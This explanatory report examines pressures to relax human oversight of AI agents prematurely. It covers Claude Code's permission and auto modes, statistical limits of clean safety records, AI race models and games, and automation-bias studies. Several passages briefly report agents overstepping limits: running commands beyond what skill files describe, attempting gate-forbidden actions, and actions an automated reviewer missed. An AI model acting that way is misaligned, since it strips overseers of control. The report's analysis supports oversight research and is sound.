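# Competitive and institutional pressures to relax AI oversight too early

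## What it means to relax oversight before the evidence supports it

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement that lets people see, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, including testing before release. It has become harder to maintain since companies began selling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Someone has to decide how many of those actions a person will review, and several pressures push that number down, sometimes before anyone has shown that reviewing fewer is safe.

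In its Manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops to ask the programmer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In a typical prompt shown in Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, and the programmer can answer yes, no, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the last answer approves a whole family of commands, and the permission lasts into later sessions on the same project. After some weeks, the programmer can have a file full of such permissions. Another option on the same prompt switches the session to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the programmer's place and the routine questions stop.

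Many users now skip the earlier stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

### Forms of oversight

The programmer began with approval before an action, where the agent does not act until a person agrees. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In review afterwards, a person reads the result or the log of what the agent did. Testing before release happens before anyone relies on the system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) add "steering", which is setting an agent's permissions and limits before it starts.

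Checks on AI agents' work can miss errors. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words. In a laboratory task, another agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer fell within the permitted error, so a check of the output alone would have passed it.

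Agents are also hard to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, so no one can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers. Approving an agent's instructions doesn't replace approving its actions either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) recorded the 144 commands an agent ran when given 39 "skills", files that tell it how to do a particular job. Two commands matched the file word for word. Fifty were of a type that appeared nowhere in the file's code, though none of those belonged to a more dangerous class than the file had described.

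One form of oversight can partly replace another, so giving one up does not necessarily mean giving up control. For example, Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, for people who would rather review the changes afterwards. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes each mode as a different tradeoff between convenience and oversight.

### Decisions and drift

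Relaxing oversight means reducing any of these forms. People sometimes do this openly. For example, Anthropic's change of default has a date, an author and published reasons, including a comparison between auto mode and human reviewers, so outsiders can dispute it.

Oversight drift is a gradual weakening of oversight in practice that no one decided on. The programmer still clicks through the prompts but no longer reads them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in automated decisions, treats a person who rubber-stamps outputs as formally in the loop but providing no meaningful oversight. Drift can also come from changes in the overseer, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills and vigilance needed for supervision. If so, the same reviewer following the same rules would catch less each year.

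The programmer's file of saved permissions falls somewhere in between. The programmer decided on every entry, and nobody ever decided on the total.

### Why relaxing can be right

Oversight takes time and delays whatever good the system would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, says that a user who faces constant requests for approval cannot start a large task and walk away. Passi and Singh accept that an agent loses much of its practical value if every action needs review. There is also a safety argument for reviewing less, because attention spent on trivial requests is not available for serious ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones.

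An agent can also gain autonomy through a record of safe operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions about the future. The permission gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* works similarly. Ordinary shell commands stop needing review after 59 clean approvals in a row if the operator will tolerate a 5% failure rate, but running code fetched from a remote server is never exempt.

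Relaxing oversight is premature when the evidence available at the time does not show that the added risk is acceptable. A firm that drops its checks on a hunch has therefore acted prematurely even if no harm follows, and a rare accident does not make a decision based on good evidence premature.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has had a person check every action of an agent, 3,000 so far, and none would have done harm. Each check costs 2 dollars. Is this enough evidence for the firm to stop checking?

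Suppose every action has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n actions is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which so clean a run would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 actions the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. (The 59 approvals above fit the same rule, since 3/59 is about 5%.)

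Doctors have used this shortcut for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication with a procedure. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warned against assuming that a technique is safe because nobody has recorded a failure.

Suppose a check would stop 80% of failures and each failure costs 10,000 dollars. At the upper bound on the failure rate, a check is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8 dollars. But if the firm bears only 1,000 dollars of each loss, with customers and strangers bearing the rest, and counts only its own share, a check is worth at most 80 cents to it.

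| | Counting the whole loss | Counting only the firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Most a check could be worth after 3,000 clean actions | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Failure rate at which a $2 check pays for itself | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Clean actions needed to bring the bound down to that rate | 12,000 | 1,200 |

The two calculations give opposite answers and very different dates for stopping. A firm that counts only its own losses accepts a tenth of the record it would need if it counted everyone's. Its staff can be careful and honest, do the arithmetic correctly, and still stop far too early, because most of the damage falls on other people.

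One can object that an upper bound is a pessimistic number to use in a cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that this kind of caution may backfire, and recommends using the full range of plausible failure rates, weighted by prior knowledge. This changes what "95%" means. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that a classical confidence statement differs from a probability that the failure rate lies below some value, which requires a prior, a starting belief about the rate.

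The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the firm dropping its checks. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely at the start, 3,000 clean actions give an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000, which makes a check worth 2.67 dollars. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of assuming very little, the estimate is about 1 in 6,000 and a check is worth 1.33 dollars. Since a check costs 2 dollars, one reasonable starting point favours keeping it and the other favours dropping it. The record is too short to settle the matter, so stopping because of it would be premature. Another 9,000 checks would cost 18,000 dollars, less than two failures would.

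The assumed 80% matters just as much. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can deploy agents reliably, varied the assumed success rate of human review and held everything else constant. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of 496 deployment policies ended up sending every case to a person. In the invented firm, a tired reviewer who catches only 20% of failures is worth at most 2 dollars a check, which is what the check costs. Poor checking thus gives the firm a reason to stop checking, though it could instead rest the reviewer or find a better check.

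Whether a change relaxes oversight also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what users wanted. The company calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each request carefully.

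### Mistakes in reading a clean record

The simplest mistake is to read no observed failures as no risk. Even a count of failure-free trials can mislead, because the 3/n rule, which estimates an upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, requires independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' evaluation reports that gave zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, and the attempts allowed in a Google report on its Gemini model ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge, so neither count can be used directly in the rule. If a report gives 0% without the number of trials, readers can't calculate a limit.

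Rare but very large losses make this worse. A $100 million failure that happens once in ten million actions adds $10 to the expected cost of each action. It would take 30 million clean actions to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to that level, so for harms of this size a clean record is nearly useless as evidence, and relaxing oversight needs some other justification.

The calculation above assumes that the agent never proposed a harmful action. Suppose instead that the firm counted only harm that occurred, while a reviewer was stopping four out of five bad actions. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would then apply to the agent and the reviewer together, and the firm would be about to remove the reviewer who had kept its record clean. Without the reviewer, the agent could cause harm at a rate of up to 1 in 200, so a check would be worth up to 40 dollars.

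*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers organisations a way to avoid this when they want to release some AI answers without human review. Experts evaluate the answers that each candidate rule would let through, because the evidence has to come from the situation that will exist after oversight is relaxed. The organisation adopts a rule only if the method can limit the error rate among the answers it lets through with a stated probability.

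A record from easier tasks or an older model has the same defect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines this problem for self-driving cars that have driven safely through autumn and winter and now face spring and summer. The old record can still count, but only if the assessor explicitly assumes that the new conditions are no worse and gives a number for their confidence in that assumption. People who carry a record over to a new model usually make the assumption without noticing.

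*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* shows how much a result can change between runs. The agent attempted an action that its gate always forbids in 4 of 54 cases in one run and 23 of 53 in a later one. The researchers think the main cause was that commands really executed in the later run, whereas earlier the agent had spent its few turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the risky step. Other things also changed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Still, anyone who had set a rule using the earlier rate would have underestimated the later one by a factor of nearly six.

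### The pressures and the evidence for them

Five pressures push people to stop checking AI work too early. Companies that compete on speed lose ground if they check more than their rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone checked. Skipping approvals saves paid time, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of submitted code changes). Reviewers become less attentive as requests repeat, and Anthropic suspects this approval fatigue is behind users' approval of 97% of Claude Code prompts, though most of those requests were probably harmless. People are also prone to automation bias, accepting an automated system's output even when other information contradicts it. Finally, AI developers use their own models to build the next ones, so the work to be checked accumulates faster just when the company most wants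 the results.

The evidence on these pressures is uneven. Formal models of competition show what follows from certain assumptions about the rivals, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. In a laboratory, researchers can plant an error and count who catches it, but the participants don't risk losing their own data. Usage records cover real work on a large scale, though a log of approvals seldom shows whether anybody read the requests. Accident investigators can trace years of small concessions, including the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety rule come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. However, they rarely study organisations that made the same concessions and had no accident. AI developers know things about their own practice that outsiders don't, and they choose what to publish. Incidents and staff testimony can establish that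 something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

Much of this evidence is also about older technology. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the empirical work on oversight it relies on predates long-running agents. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review a machine's suggestions apply to people who supervise its actions.

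## Models of AI races and the laboratory games that test them

The effects of competition between AI companies are hard to study directly because nobody can observe the same industry with and without it. Economists and game theorists therefore build models in which hypothetical companies trade safety against speed, and a few researchers have paid people to play the companies in laboratory games.

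### A race with a single decision

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

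A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

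With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.31, the runner-up could win by dropping almost all of its precautions. If e were 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead, and the risk would be 40%.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it shrinks the lead. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting and leads are bigger, so the leader can usually be careful and still win.

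Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is just behind the leader also knows that a small cut in safety would let it win. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne). In the same example, this gives a risk of 50% with two teams and 80% with five, a little lower than when every team knows every team's capability.

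### Two firms that watch each other

In that model, each team chooses once and can't see the others' choices in time to react. Real companies can slow down when a rival does. Several AI executives endorsed doing so in September 2026 under the name "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace without a government making them.

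At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g, which is below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed.

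Suppose that both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g and face no risk. Their profits grow at g(α − β), and with a discount rate of r, each dollar of current profit flow gives the firm a value of 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster arrives, works like extra discounting. The value is then 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). (If the hazard rises as the firms pull further ahead, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh call it the effective hazard.) Comparing the two values, pacing is at least as good as racing when

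λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This is also the condition for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy to be an equilibrium. Under that strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader chooses its best response, and two level firms stay on the threshold together. In their example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, so the cutoff is 0.5. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in this example.

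| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs differ because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, which is 1.0 here. If its rival slows too, the firm avoids half of the harm that the rival's progress would have done to its profits, so the net cost is 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, slowing down is worthwhile only if both firms do it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. It earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Both firms may therefore race because each expects the other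 to, even though they would prefer to pace together.

Faster safety research helps in this model. If g rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and only pacing would remain at a constant hazard of 0.9.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Suppose a firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay L. A firm that breaks the pacing arrangement can then race unseen for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of at most about 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the delay is longer, a firm gains by cheating even though its rival will start racing once it finds out. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the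 delay is, and above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing more about rivals was dangerous. The results differ because of timing. In a single decision, a runner-up can use information about its rivals to work out how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use that information to catch and punish a rival that speeds up. Whether openness between AI companies would make them safer therefore depends on how fast they can react.

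Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about how danger affects a race. In Tan's model, firms decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and the first to deploy takes nearly everything. A catastrophe hurts both firms, whichever of them caused it, so the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting and cancels out. A bigger potential disaster therefore deters neither firm, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that enough danger rules out constant racing. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether waiting reduces the danger. Tan assumes that the rival will press on regardless, so a firm that waits faces the same disaster without any chance of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down controls the risk until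 its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too.

### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hope to gain. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

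| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, which excludes everyone else's losses. It nearly stops capability research. Progress continues because computing power doubles every six months, which makes the remaining research more productive.

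Racing labs go fast because each requires a much larger reduction in hazard before it will accept another month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. It would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, and it needs another 7.5 points to make up for that. In total it needs a reduction of about 8.3 points, 33 times what the common rule requires.

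Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs first count all the hazard they cause, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which is addressed first. Gan reports the contest's average share over the two orders, 65%.

Restraint by one lab reduces risk much less than a rule for all of them. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to slow down together would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which Fudenberg and Koh don't make, that labs fix their research shares once. Labs in Gan's model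 therefore can't respond to a broken pledge by speeding up, which is the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. If companies behave like this, better oversight would still reduce risk, but by less than a calculation at constant speed suggests.

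Adding labs has a similar effect to adding teams in the older model. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, the share spent on capability research can fall as labs join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan notes that *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

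These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgement. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race that fast, given the other assumptions, but not whether it is that strong in reality.

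The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no contest of any strength then produces this result. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10%, below the second limit, but they asked a broader question, and Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. With a risk of 25%, labs in the model still race, but the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the average share of that gap due to the contest falls to 44%.

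### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online, told them that each represented a company in a technological race, and had them choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company one step forward and an Unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 coins, worth £2. Before collecting, the winner faced a possible "setback" that would wipe out all of their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

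Even at the 90% risk setting, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 coins each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 coins. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7 coins.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no relationship.

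The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the lower risk may not be the reason, because the groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the regressions adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

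The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates were reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression registered in advance, neither the opponent's last move nor race position was significant at the 5% level.

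Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything earlier in the race. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it provides some evidence about how people behave within a competition but can't show that competition made them less safe. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the models above are about disasters that everyone shares.

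The game derives from evolutionary models in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In such models, a population of companies plays many races, and companies tend to copy strategies that earn more. Fernández Domingos and Han used four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. According to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the theory with fairly strong copying predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People in the experiment played very differently. The theory fits their behavior best when copying is so weak that a company comparing itself with one that earns 10 coins more adopts the better strategy only 52.5% of the time. The choice between strategies is then close to random, so the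 fit is poor evidence that the theory explains what people did.

### Language models playing the race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average, but more than half of its games matched none of the common patterns of play that the researchers found across people and models.

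A model can produce a sensible-looking move without following the game. To check for this, Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and changed the story around the game. The story affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe, although the game was identical either way. The seven models in the main comparison may follow the game better than Qwen does, but the researchers did not run these tests on them. For now, simulated races of this kind are weak evidence about what companies would do, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

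### When competition favours safety

Companies compete on more than speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost an agency money through fines or lost reputation, and the agency can pay for more safety training to reduce accidents. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

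For example, suppose two firms sell products that are partial substitutes. Each spends 50 cents per customer, including the cost of accidents, and no customer would pay more than a dollar. If safety training cuts one firm's cost to 35 cents, it can sell more. By Tsoy's formula, with products halfway to perfect substitutes, its profit rises from 100 to 196 before the cost of the training, while its rival's profit falls from 100 to 81. The industry gains 77, but the first firm gains 96 and would pay up to that much for the training, because part of its gain comes from taking its rival's business.

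Gan's labs raced for the same reason. A firm gains from taking business from others, so it overinvests in whatever attracts that business. That can mean speed, if customers reward an early release, or accident prevention, if accidents are expensive for the firm that causes them. The hypothetical firm in the previous section bore only a tenth of the losses from its agent's failures, so it would have had much less reason to invest in preventing them.

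Tsoy's result is less reassuring about model developers, which may invest too little in safety because the access fees they negotiate repay only part of the value their safety work creates for others. The analysis also covers only lower-impact failures, such as toxic language or bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. Customers can punish a company whose chatbot insults them, but they have little way of noticing a weakness that has not yet caused harm.

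Tan proposes making firms liable for large disasters. In a race between two players, a catastrophe that costs each of them D costs 2D in total, and a private liability of that size would remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. Nobody could collect the money after a disaster that ended civilisation, but Tan argues that a firm can't know in advance how bad a failure would be, so the prospect of paying for a survivable one would deter it from taking the risk. This only works if the firm expects to be able to pay, because a company that would go bankrupt long before covering its share has less to fear. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, which makes coming second less bad. Lower enmity has the same effect in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

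Self-interest can also be enough to keep firms from racing at all times, even without these measures. Above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the firms care only about their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain. In this model, the firms' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is therefore matter as much as how hard they compete.

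### From speed to oversight

None of this work observes anyone supervising an AI system. In Gan's model, labs race without cutting safety work. They keep 5% of their computing power for safety throughout and speed up research with computing power taken from serving customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Players give up safety to move faster only in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and in the laboratory game, where "safety" is a single number or a button. "Safety" there could stand for human review of an agent's actions, but it could equally stand for alignment research or time spent testing.

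The claim that competition weakens everyday oversight is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Having a person approve each action slows an agent down, and a company in a hurry has a reason to remove delays. But the company might save time elsewhere instead. It might also keep checks that save time overall, since an agent that deletes the wrong database can delay its users longer than a week of approvals would.

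A race could also weaken oversight even if companies kept every check. In Gan's baseline, the second half of the progress in capability occurs in the last three of the 18 months, as does three quarters of the hazard. Reviewers following the same rules would have much less time to learn how each new system fails. To show that competition also leads companies to drop checks, researchers would need evidence from the companies themselves, such as a record of a test cut short because a rival was about to release a model.

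## Experiments on people who check automated systems

Experiments with planted errors measure oversight more directly than the race models, in which safety was a number that firms chose. In several recent experiments, the catch rate, or the share of errors that people stopped, was low.

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons. A radiologist who accepts a computer's result despite contrary signs in the image shows automation bias. One who starts the morning carefully but later stops concentrating has lost vigilance. People who search for something rare, such as cancer in a screening clinic, tend to overlook it because they have learned not to expect it. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies, since rest won't help a reviewer who trusts the computer too much.

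### Following wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the system was a sham that let the researchers control when it was wrong. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

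| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Its members averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

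The fall from 80% to 20% reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so the results can't show how the radiologists would have scored alone. If the inexperienced readers would have got half of the mammograms right without suggestions, then correct suggestions raised their score by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, also notes that the sham system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often such advice misleads them in a clinic.

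AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers examine 60 cases without help, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In 14 of the cases, the tool had failed to mark the cancer. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the order could have affected the result, though a second look at the same cases would more likely help than hurt. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations also pushed accuracy below what participants achieved without AI.

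False alarms had the opposite effect in Chen's study. In 14 other cases, the tool marked something suspicious where there was no cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. Perhaps a mark gives the reader a particular spot to inspect and dismiss, while an unmarked image gives no reason to look harder. If so, an automated check could make people less careful about whatever it lets through. For example, a programmer who knows that a classifier screens an agent's commands may pay less attention to the commands that pass.

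False alarms can be harmful, however. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the AI. With only three readers at each experience level, this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and it plainly didn't in the mammography experiment.

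### Doctors given wrong answers by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

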